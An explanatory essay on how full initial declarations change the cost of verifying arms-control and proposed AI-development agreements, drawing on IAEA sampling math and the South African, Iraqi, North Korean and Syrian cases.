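# How full disclosure at the outset changes the cost of verifying AI development

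## What a declaration does to the work of checking

Verification means finding out whether a party keeps to the rules it has accepted. In arms control, the party usually starts by declaring what it has and what it has done, and inspectors then test that declaration against what they find. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way since the 1960s, and since 2023 a few researchers have proposed much the same arrangement for the companies and states that build the most capable artificial intelligence. How much faster, cheaper and more certain is checking when a full declaration comes first, and what does it still leave unchecked?

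A declaration is a party's own formal account of what it has and has done, given to an inspector to check. The first is the baseline declaration, against which inspectors measure every later change. The declaring party may be a state or a company, and the inspector may be an international agency, another state or an auditor. Some papers on AI call them the "Prover" and the "Verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. The practice of declaring is older than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna inspectorate that checks civilian nuclear programmes. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace it to countries that exported reactors and uranium. These exporters made buyers declare a peaceful purpose, and some sent inspectors to measure the material and take samples home for analysis.

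A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs in it. A state that truthfully lists nine stores of plutonium but omits a tenth has made a correct but incomplete declaration. For decades the IAEA checked that declarations were correct but mostly trusted that they were complete. Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reform of its inspections in the 1990s, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) that inspectors worked on the "tacit assumption" that a state's first report was complete until the case of South Africa in 1991, after which they routinely checked for completeness.

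In AI, the things to declare are models, computations and machines. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer finds through a training run. During the run, computers pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. The computers use AI chips, which are processors that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. A cluster is a group of these chips working together, and a data centre is the building that supplies one or more clusters with power and cooling.

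In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their proposal to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The description of use would include model weights, code, the data used in training and deployment, and intermediate results of the computations. The researchers also distinguish between whether a declaration is true and whether the activity it describes is lawful. A developer might truthfully report that it trained a model on forbidden biological data and hope that the inspector doesn't notice.

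The cost of verification has four parts: the inspector's effort, the time it takes to reach a conclusion, the access the inspector demands, and the secrets that checking exposes. These costs mean little without a stated level of confidence, because an inspector can reduce them by checking less. The usual measure of confidence is detection probability, the chance that a check of a given size finds a violation of a given size. Residual doubt is the uncertainty about compliance that remains after checking. Some always remains; the IAEA, for example, offers governments credible assurance but does not claim that it can offer absolute assurance.

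### From a search to a sample

An inspector with no list has to search without knowing how many places there are to check. She cannot tell what fraction she has covered, and a month without a discovery is hard to interpret. A list gives her the total, so she can check a random sample of entries and calculate how likely she would have been to miss a cheat.

Suppose the list has *N* entries, of which *d* are false, and the inspector checks *n* of them. Any one false entry escapes the draw with probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* of them escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the chance of missing them all that the inspector can accept, setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

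*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

The IAEA (2022) gives this formula in its safeguards glossary, with the instruction to round up. The formula is approximate because each entry the inspector draws changes the odds for the next. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in every case relevant to nuclear inspection, it gives either the same number of samples as the exact calculation requires or up to three more.

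Suppose an inspector samples a list of 1,000 entries and accepts a 5% chance of finding none of the false entries. If ten entries are false, she needs to check 259. If fifty are false, the formula gives 58.2, which rounds up to 59. If only one is false, she needs to check 950, nearly the whole list. The table adds the three levels of confidence that the IAEA commonly uses, 20%, 50% and 90%.

| False entries among 1,000 | Checks for 20% detection | 50% | 90% | 95% |
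|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 | 950 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 46 | 59 |

The inspector works out *d* from the smallest violation that matters. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If each container on the list is declared to hold one kilogram, a thief must empty at least eight containers to get that much. An inspector of AI development could reason the same way. If each entry accounts for one week of work by one cluster, and a prohibited training run needs ten such weeks, hiding the run takes at least ten false entries, and the inspector should check 259 entries. She might do so by re-execution, which means rerunning a sampled part of the declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result.

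Dividing the declaration more finely can reduce the work further. If each of those weekly entries is split into ten parts, the list grows to 10,000 entries, 100 of them false. The formula now gives 296 checks, but each covers a tenth as much computing, so together they amount to about 30 of the old ones. This assumes that a smaller check takes less work and that all ten parts of a false entry are false.

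These calculations assume that an inspector who checks a false entry recognises it as false. But instruments have errors, and an evader can exploit them by taking a little from many items instead of everything from a few. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency allows for this. Its inspectors treat an item as defective when the measured value is more than three standard deviations below the declared one. If the instrument's standard deviation is 15% of the true value, a container missing 45% of its contents passes half of the time. If it is 0.5%, a shortfall of only 1.5% is detected half of the time, but measurements this accurate are usually scarce. The detection probability is therefore roughly the chance of drawing a false item multiplied by the chance of recognising it, and the agency assumes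 that the evader picks whatever number of items makes this probability lowest.

Bevill and colleagues give the example of a large uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders on its books, of which inspectors measure 137. The evader's best plan is to take nearly all the uranium-235 from a single enriched cylinder, which supplies four fifths of the goal, and the remaining fifth from the stock of depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of picking that cylinder. Their chance of detecting the theft across the whole plant is 11.2%. The parameters are invented, though Bevill and colleagues call them representative of real calculations. The chance of detection is low because the samples are small and the cylinders are large. When one item holds most of what a cheat needs, the chance of detection is close to the bottom of the range in the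 table's first row.

### The path off the list

Suppose the inspector checks all 1,000 entries with perfect instruments. She then knows that every entry is correct, but she has learned nothing about whether there is a tenth plutonium store or a cluster missing from the list, because every item she checked came from the list.

Weak detection of undeclared items weakens the whole regime, because the evader chooses where to cheat. If inspectors would detect a violation among the declared items with 95% probability and one outside them with 20%, a rational evader cheats outside the declaration and faces a 20% chance of detection. Raising the 20% to 40% would double that chance, while raising the 95% to 99% would leave it unchanged. Baker and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They divide verification into four tasks, and the regime is about as strong as the weakest of them. The tasks are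 confirming that declared uses took place as described, confirming that those uses obey the rules, ruling out hidden uses of known clusters, and ruling out hidden clusters.

The 20% figure is approximate because the evader can also mix routes. Running part of a forbidden computation on a hidden cluster and hiding the rest within the margin of error at a declared one may work better than either route alone. Bevill and colleagues show that mixing can never help the inspector in the worst case, because an evader who can combine routes can still use only the weakest, so 20% is a ceiling. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against mixing, for instance by checking each route for violations half the size of those the agreement as a whole aims to catch.

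How much a clean inspection should reduce suspicion depends on how likely the checks were to catch cheating. If an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion that a state is cheating and finds nothing, her suspicion should fall to about 0.6% if her checks would have caught a cheat 95% of the time. If they would have caught one only 20% of the time, it should fall only to about 8%, so a long inspection of an honest-looking list can leave a well-informed rival almost as worried as before.

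### What else a detailed account gives the inspector

A declared list can be sampled at random, but for checking that it is complete, it is more important to compare its entries with evidence that others may hold. Hooper described how the agency compares a state's declaration with inspection results, satellite images, trade journals, technical papers and information from third parties, then raises any inconsistency with the state. It also checks whether the declaration is internally consistent, that is, whether production, imports and stocks of uranium fit the use that the declared programme implies. Such comparisons reveal little when a declaration is vague, whereas specific dates and quantities can conflict with a shipping record that the declaring party has forgotten or never knew about.

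With suitable equipment, some of this comparison can happen almost at once. The IAEA glossary describes systems that match events an operator has declared with events recorded by the agency's own instruments in the plant. When the two agree, the operator can take a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel before long-term storage. If the operator declared the contents a year later, inspectors would have only the sealed canister and the operator's claim about what was in it.

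Checking totals can even reveal some activity that the declaring party has left out. For example, the operators of a declared reactor can secretly make plutonium by slipping undeclared uranium into the core. The declared fuel is all present and every entry about it is true, but the reactor's measured power may reveal the extra production. The AI counterpart is a forbidden training run on a cluster that the inspector knows about. The proposed remedy is compute accounting, in which the inspector estimates all the work the known chips could have done, compares it with the declared uses, and seeks an explanation for any gap. This works only for chips the inspector knows of, so finding hidden clusters still depends on intelligence services, whistleblowers and searches. Baker and colleagues judge that the technical methods will probably stay open to evasion until much more research is done, whereas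 whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

A declaration also reduces what the inspector has to prove. Without one, a government that wants to act must show that hidden material serves a forbidden purpose, or that a secret data centre trained a forbidden model. Where the rules require a full declaration, any omission or falsehood is itself a breach. To prove an omission, the inspector needs to show only that the item exists and is not on the list. That is much easier, provided the discrepancy is real. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, an honest item fails about once in 740 measurements, so 259 checks of an honest list have a roughly 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Following up false alarms takes time on both sides, and inspectors who treated every mismatch as a breach would soon accuse an honest party.

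The IAEA's inspection schedule gives the clearest sign that wider disclosure can reduce routine checking. Since 1997 states have been able to sign an additional protocol, under which they declare far more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and admit inspectors to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared in the state as a whole, it may lighten the checks on declared material. Hooper, writing for the IAEA, reports that the target for detecting a sudden diversion of plutonium in spent fuel went from three months to a year, and for plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel assemblies from one month to three. Anyone who diverts spent fuel still needs a plant to extract the plutonium, so confidence that no secret plant exists gives inspectors longer to notice the diversion. The agency did not lighten checks on enrichment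 and reprocessing plants or on material already fit for weapons.

This is good evidence that greater openness can reduce inspection effort, but not that declarations alone can, because the same package included wider access and new techniques such as environmental sampling. Hooper expected the reduction to free some resources for the search for undeclared activity, but thought it already clear that they would not be enough.

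### What it costs to declare

The declaring party must first find, reconcile and keep the records, which for a large AI developer would include training data, code and saved intermediate results from months of computation. Some of the work the inspector saves is therefore transferred to the party under inspection. This may still be efficient, since that party knows where its records are. Hooper wrote that inspectors who want to establish whether a declaration is complete may also need to see people and places that the state has no legal duty to show them, and that they cannot do this without a high level of cooperation.

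In AI, the risk of exposing secrets is a bigger drawback of a declaration than the paperwork. The declaration that Baker and colleagues propose has two parts. The first, an account of how a developer uses its chips, would contain the weights and algorithms at the core of its business, which a thief could use directly. The second, an account of which data centres the developer owns, would reveal less, although an enemy might use it as a list of targets. They point out that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. For the first part, they suggest hardware that runs an agreed test on encrypted data and reveals little more than "pass" or "fail". Such hardware exists, but they expect current versions to be vulnerable to hacking.

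A declaration can also let the declaring party direct the inspector's attention. Before the reforms of the 1990s, the IAEA drew its conclusions one location at a time, at locations that states had themselves named. A state could therefore keep inspectors occupied with the honest part of its programme while it cheated elsewhere. Padding the list can also divert inspectors. If the party adds 9,000 trivial entries to a list of 1,000, and ten are still false, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence of finding at least one false entry rises from 259 to 2,589. Inspectors can defend themselves by sorting the list into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately, as the IAEA does, but they begin the sorting from the declaring party's own descriptions.

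Whether an early declaration is worth these drawbacks varies from case to case. It depends on what the party declared and whether it did so before inspectors arrived or only after they had found something. It also depends on what evidence the inspectors had from sources other than the party, how long they took to reach a conclusion, and how much doubt remained when they did.

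## South Africa: disclosure after the weapons were gone

South Africa secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons before opening itself to full inspection under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most states promise never to acquire them. It declared its nuclear material and facilities in October 1991 but did not admit that it had made bombs until March 1993. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the government committee that oversaw the dismantling, described South Africa as the only country to have willingly given up a nuclear weapons capability and then joined the treaty. The state was willing to be inspected by the IAEA, but much of the evidence was already gone.

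### From dismantlement to admission

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the government decided to stop making nuclear weapons in November 1989. On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle six finished devices and an unfinished seventh. Their explosive material was highly enriched uranium (HEU), uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Armscor, the state arms company, melted the HEU down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the HEU on the night of 5 September, and the safeguards agreement that let the IAEA inspect the material took effect on 16 September.

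That month the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked its Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. South Africa had not yet submitted one. The IAEA's agreements already gave it the right to look for undeclared material, but it had usually trusted that states' declarations were complete. The discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme earlier in 1991 had shaken member states' confidence in that practice. The Director General assigned the South African verification to a team of senior safeguards staff.

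The IAEA received South Africa's initial report on 30 October 1991. Until then it had inspected only a research reactor, a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material and a nuclear power station. The report added enrichment plants and a large stock of HEU but did not mention weapons. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that outside observers correctly guessed where the HEU had come from, although South Africa had no duty to explain it. Stumpf defends the silence on the same ground, arguing that the treaty applies from the date a state joins and that the General Conference had asked about material and facilities, not about projects that had ended. The government considered disclosing the weapons program when it joined the treaty but decided against it.

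In 1992 the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide. Their hosts told them that the air force used it as a store and workshop. The team took environmental samples, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive there. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap for an underground test, and Stumpf later wrote that a corrugated iron shed went up over one of them in 1987. The inspectors had almost certainly visited that shed without recognising what it covered.

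Officials also told the team about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay. The inspectors did not visit the site because construction had never begun. A year later they learned that the reactor could have produced plutonium, and tritium for more powerful bombs. Strictly speaking, neither omission made the initial report false, because South Africa was required to give the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities rather than a history of its intentions.

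De Klerk gave Parliament that history on 24 March 1993 and opened the former weapons sites and their records to the IAEA. Officials acting on his orders had finished destroying the programme's documentation the day before. Two members of the inspection team, already in the country, visited the main weapons facilities on 25 March.

### Rebuilding the production of enriched uranium

The hardest question was whether South Africa had declared all the HEU it had ever made. The pilot enrichment plant had produced HEU between January 1978 and November 1989, and no IAEA inspector had watched it run.

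An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.7% is uranium-235. It separates this into a small amount of product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with a lower one. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so over the life of the plant

*F*·*x*_F = *P*·*x*_P + *D*·*x*_D + *L*.

Here *F*, *P* and *D* are the masses of feed, product and depleted uranium, each *x* is the fraction of that mass that is uranium-235, and *L* is the uranium-235 that escaped or remains in the equipment. If the declared figures make the right-hand side smaller than the left, somebody either measured badly or kept back some HEU.

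Some invented figures show why these two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and makes 90% enriched product and 0.5% depleted uranium with no losses. The product then contains about 212 kilograms of uranium-235 and the depleted uranium about 499. A 5% error in measuring the enrichment of the depleted uranium shifts the balance by 25 kilograms, the amount of uranium-235 in HEU that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors faced the same difficulty at South Africa's real plant. Stumpf says that its more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Because depleted uranium was worth little, the operators had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analysed them as accurately as the inspectors later needed.

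The team started with the paperwork. South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, which the inspectors said were not enough. It then added the plant's accounts and electricity consumption, the records of a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium for power stations, records of past movements of nuclear material, including imports, and its own yearly estimates of missing material. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors spot-checked the mass of data for consistency and closely examined the periods when output had fluctuated.

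They then calculated the uranium-235 balance, leaving out the corporation's own estimates of missing material because the measurements behind them were too uncertain. Managers had been unwilling, for example, to stop production so that staff could drain the condensers and measure their contents.

A uranium-235 balance would not reveal a hidden batch of natural uranium if the operator also hid all the HEU and depleted uranium made from it, because the same amount of uranium-235 would be missing from both sides. The plant would still have had to run, so the team compared declared production with electricity use, the hours each part of the plant was available, and the registers of feed and product. The electricity data began only in 1980, so the team could not use them to check the plant's first period of HEU production, from January 1978 to August 1979, which supplied the HEU for the first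 bomb.

Finally, the inspectors traced the HEU after it left the plant. The corporation had blended some of it into fuel for the power station and turned some into metal, part of which became fuel for the research reactor. The records of the plants that did this work agreed with the initial report, and the inspectors took many measurements of the uranium itself.

By September 1992 the IAEA had found no evidence that South Africa had omitted any facility or material from its declaration. But it had found "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants. It suspected poor bookkeeping, because the pilot plant had never had a formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium.

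The team made four more visits over the following year. It questioned officials, reviewed many thousands of records and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the pilot plant's design. This work greatly reduced that plant's discrepancy, and in September 1993 the IAEA judged that the remainder was within the normal uncertainty of such records. It also judged that the declared HEU was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The agency was still working on the larger plant's discrepancy, which it had given a lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. Neither of the agency's two reports gives the size of either discrepancy in kilograms, so outsiders can't calculate how much undeclared HEU could fall within the remaining uncertainty.

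It is hard to say how much the admission of March 1993 helped to settle the HEU balance. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, links the two. He describes a wider examination of material flows after the admission, and credits the result to a tally of previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. The IAEA gave the admission a smaller role at the time. It attributed the reduction to consultations with the corporation and a closer reading of old plant records, and found that the weapons uranium was already under safeguards when the agreement took effect in 1991. On that account, the admission explained why South Africa had the HEU but added none to the stock it had declared.

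### What the admission opened

After the admission, the inspectors also had to establish whether the weapons programme had really ended. But they could now interview the people who had built the bombs and compare Armscor's dismantling records with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. Both organisations had kept records of the same HEU, so a missing quantity should have appeared as a mismatch. The team concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had been returned.

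Other parts of the record were less complete. Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because both regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that it saw no indication that substantial amounts were missing. Inspectors compared the identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks and found that they matched. But no one had kept records of how workers took apart the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test.

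The inspectors also visited the workshops, storage vaults and test ranges, including some sites they had identified themselves. Kelley reports that they unexpectedly found traces of HEU at one firing site. They attributed these to a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU, an explanation they could hardly have tested without access to the workshop. In July 1993 they watched South Africa fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

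Kelley, a US weapons engineer then on the IAEA's staff, estimates that the field investigation of the weapons claim took about 30 person-days, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds. The inspectors drove hired cars and stayed in ordinary hotels. His figures suggest that when a government cooperates, inspectors can check the history of a small weapons programme with little labour, but that cooperation does much less to reduce the work of measuring old uranium.

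The bombs were already gone by October 1991, but an admission then would have let inspectors study papers that officials later destroyed. Kelley's first lesson from the case is that states should not destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly. But bomb designs are dangerous to keep. The IAEA team itself recommended that South Africa destroy any remaining parts, drawings and photographs that could reveal the design, and that it keep the archive records for only three more months. Kelley says that in the late 1990s the IAEA also lost its own files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and that staff shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. Later researchers therefore have little more than summary reports and memories to test the IAEA's conclusions against.

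### Ten months, two years and nineteen years

By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 monthly missions to South Africa and inspected individual sites more than 150 times. It settled some questions about the case sooner than others.

| Question | Starting date | IAEA's conclusion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the initial report omit facilities or material? | 30 October 1991 | No evidence of omissions, September 1992 | 10 months |
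| Did the declared HEU match what the pilot plant could have made? | 30 October 1991 | Consistent, September 1993 | 22 months |
| Had the weapons programme ended? | 24 March 1993 | No indication that usable sensitive components remained, September 1993 | 5½ months |
| Was all nuclear material in peaceful use, with no sign of anything undeclared? | 16 September 1991 | Yes, for the year 2010 | 19 years |

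The last conclusion is the closest the IAEA comes to saying that a state has nothing hidden, and the agency had never before reached it for South Africa. Minty, South Africa's governor at the IAEA, said it had taken nearly 18 years from the end of the weapons programme, and he saw this as evidence that the process is thorough.

More than half of the delay had a legal cause. The IAEA draws this conclusion only for states that have both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The model protocol dates from 1997, and South Africa adopted its own in September 2002, 11 years into the 19. The other eight years are harder to explain. Kelley says that inspectors kept watch on former weapons equipment until 2004, and that working out how much HEU was in some of the waste took until 2012. The IAEA reached its conclusion for 2010, so it evidently did not need to resolve the waste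 question first.

The technical difficulties would have slowed even the most willing state. South Africa could open its buildings and archives, but it couldn't supply measurements its operators had never taken. It also withheld the shipping documents for its uranium imports and the names of the foreign companies that had sold it the uranium, so inspectors couldn't check those imports against the sellers' papers. In 1993 it also put foreign suppliers and military delivery systems off limits. Kelley, who worked under these restrictions, thought them reasonable and says they did not prevent a resolution.

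Libya disclosed its programme in December 2003, while its equipment and papers still existed. The programme was failing, and Western intelligence agencies already knew much about Libya's dealings with the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology. According to Kelley, they did not know that Libya also had drawings and instructions for a bomb. Two security-cleared inspectors from nuclear-weapon states used these documents to decide which manufacturing capabilities to look for, instead of guessing at the design. In September 2004, South Africa's delegation told the IAEA in *Statement by Mr AS Minty* that Libya's cooperation and prompt access had enabled the agency to understand the undeclared programme. But Libya could not give inspectors access to its suppliers' records. In 2004 the IAEA was still trying to establish where Libya had obtained its uranium hexafluoride,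 the gas used in enrichment, and no search inside Libya could show whether other copies of the bomb drawings existed abroad.

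## Iraq, North Korea and Syria: false and partial declarations

Iraq, North Korea and Syria each gave inspectors a declaration under pressure and left out important information. Iraq had lost a war, North Korea had to give the IAEA a list of its nuclear material after joining the NPT, and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes. South Africa's officials had helped inspectors fill gaps in old records, but in these three countries inspectors first had to discover that there were gaps.

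### Iraq: a claim that came too late

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear material. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. That August the Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure", and Iraq produced a series of documents under that name over the following years.

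Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a one-page denial that it had a nuclear programme. In *Verifying Iraq's Declaration*, an interview published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a former inspector recalls the IAEA replying that Iraq could not declare this because it already had a declared programme. A new version in spring 1992 ran to a few dozen pages and was still sketchy. By 1996 or 1997 the declaration had grown to several thousand pages, and the agency told the Security Council that it was acceptable.

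Iraq expanded its declaration because inspectors kept finding evidence that contradicted it. For example, Iraq claimed that a site called Tarmiya was an ordinary electrical factory. Inspectors wiped surfaces there with cloths, and laboratories found traces of nuclear material in the dust on the cloths. Purely electrical work could not explain those traces, and Iraq had to admit what the plant was for.

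UNSCOM had less evidence to work with. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared missiles and chemical and biological weapons, apparently to keep inspectors from finding them. It began to admit this in March 1992. But no inspector had watched the destruction and Iraq had few records of it, so Iraq had also destroyed the best evidence that it was complying.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq had first admitted making biological agents for military use only a month earlier, and it still denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel fled, Iraqi officials blamed him for the concealment. They admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and disclosed a 1990 crash plan to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel. They also led inspectors to more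 than half a million pages of documents, stored in boxes at a chicken farm.

Kamel's defection showed that Iraq had lied in its declarations for four years. Kamel, who was well placed to know, also told UN interviewers in Jordan that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. Inspectors could check the declarations against the papers from the farm, but they had no comparable way to check his claim that no weapons were left.

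UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and a successor body began work there in November 2002. Resolution 1441 gave Iraq 30 days to submit another declaration, and on 7 December it delivered about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, who led the new inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that most of it repeated earlier documents and seemed to contain no new evidence that would settle the open questions.

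The difficulty was one of subtraction. If *M* is the number of weapons a state made, *U* the number it used and *D* the number it destroyed, the number remaining is

*R* = *M* − *U* − *D*.

Inspectors depended heavily on Iraqi testimony for all three terms on the right. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Blix described an Iraqi air force document indicating that it had dropped 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The discrepancy might have been a clerical error, but the inspectors could not assume so. Iraq had also declared that it made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, and Blix had no convincing evidence for either claim.

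Early in 2003 Iraq dug up a pit where it said it had destroyed biological bombs, and offered to test the soil at a site where it said it had dumped the anthrax. Blix told the Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, that excavating the pit might, at best, establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there. Someone would still have to confirm how many it had made (*M*), because without that number even a perfect measurement of how many were destroyed (*D*) leaves the number remaining (*R*) unknown.

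The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. Iraq's claim was therefore largely true, although the New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions during the occupation, all made before 1991. The Survey Group could search an occupied country, read captured archives and question detained officials, which was more access than any inspector could have expected while the government was still in power.

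### North Korea: ninety grams of plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration. The country had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel. It said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in March 1990, extracting about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. The IAEA's threshold for a bomb is 8 kilograms, about 90 times that amount.

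Inspectors arrived within weeks and took samples of the plutonium and of dust from the equipment. They could date the reprocessing because plutonium contains its own clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the americium already in the fuel, so newly separated plutonium contains almost none. From then on, every atom of plutonium-241 that decays leaves an atom of americium behind. If *r* is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms, the time since separation is

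*t* ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + *r*) years.

The formula ignores the americium's own decay, which makes little difference over a few years because its half-life is more than 400 years. A ratio of 0.05 means about one year has passed, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in March 1990, samples taken in mid-1992 should all have given a ratio of about 0.115. Instead, the IAEA found several ages, which pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

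Careless purification could explain some of this spread. If the operators had failed to remove all the americium in 1990, the plutonium would look older than it was, not younger, so the 1991 date needed another explanation. The operators could have purified the same plutonium a second time, which would have reset its apparent age without adding to the total amount.

A different ratio made it hard to accept that explanation as complete. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239. Reprocessing does not change this ratio, and a little plutonium always ends up in the liquid waste. If the declared plutonium and the declared waste had come from the same fuel, their ratios would have matched, but they did not. Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, compared them to a pair of gloves that don't match. There was probably more plutonium, and more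 waste, than had been declared.

The IAEA found the contradiction within months, partly because the declaration was specific. North Korea had given one date, one source of fuel and one quantity, and a few specks of dust were enough to contradict it. The evidence was also still in the plant, and removing every particle from a reprocessing line is very difficult. It is not at all clear that an AI training run leaves traces this durable.

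But the IAEA could not tell from these ratios how much plutonium North Korea had made, because a gram and ten kilograms from the same batch have the same ratios. To estimate the total, the agency needed to measure the waste, and American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden some of it at two sites near the reactor. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which takes place outside the routine schedule and can include undeclared sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

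The reactor's fuel offered another way to estimate the total. The reactor started up in 1986 and shut down for a long period in 1989. If the operators replaced the fuel during that shutdown, they could have reprocessed the old fuel in secret. Measurements of a few hundred rods, chosen by their position in the core, would have shown whether the fuel had been there since startup. In 1994 North Korea unloaded all of the roughly 8,000 rods without letting the IAEA choose which ones to set aside, and mixed them so that nobody could tell where in the core each had been.

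North Korea might therefore have had as little as 90 grams of plutonium or, as American intelligence agencies thought possible, enough for one or possibly two bombs. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparison of the IAEA's work in North Korea, Iraq, South Africa and Libya, noted two decades later that the agency had still not verified the 1992 declaration. By then North Korea had tested nuclear weapons and expelled the inspectors.

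### Syria: nineteen open issues

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than a thousand people. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare any they have to its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the following summer, a joint OPCW-UN mission had shipped them abroad for destruction. Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW at the time, recalled in a speech in Berlin (Uzumcu (2024)) that more than 30 countries and the European Union paid into a fund for the mission. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it allowed the OPCW to remove the chemicals during a civil war, when searching for them would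 have been close to impossible.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine it, and over the following years the Syrian government amended it more than a dozen times. In March 2017, nearly three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, the Syrian air force used sarin in attacks again. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks, along with any chemical weapons it still had. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 member states suspended its voting rights.

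The OPCW counts as "outstanding issues" the gaps and contradictions that Syria has to explain. In 2022, 20 of the 24 issues raised since 2014 were still open. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026) lists 26 issues, of which 19 were open. Three more issues closed in about four years, but two were added, so the number open fell by only one. The count is crude, because one issue may concern a missing document and another a large quantity of nerve agent. The OPCW describes the 19 as a serious concern because they involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared.

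After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successors let in OPCW inspectors, who began visiting sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The new authorities also reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation.

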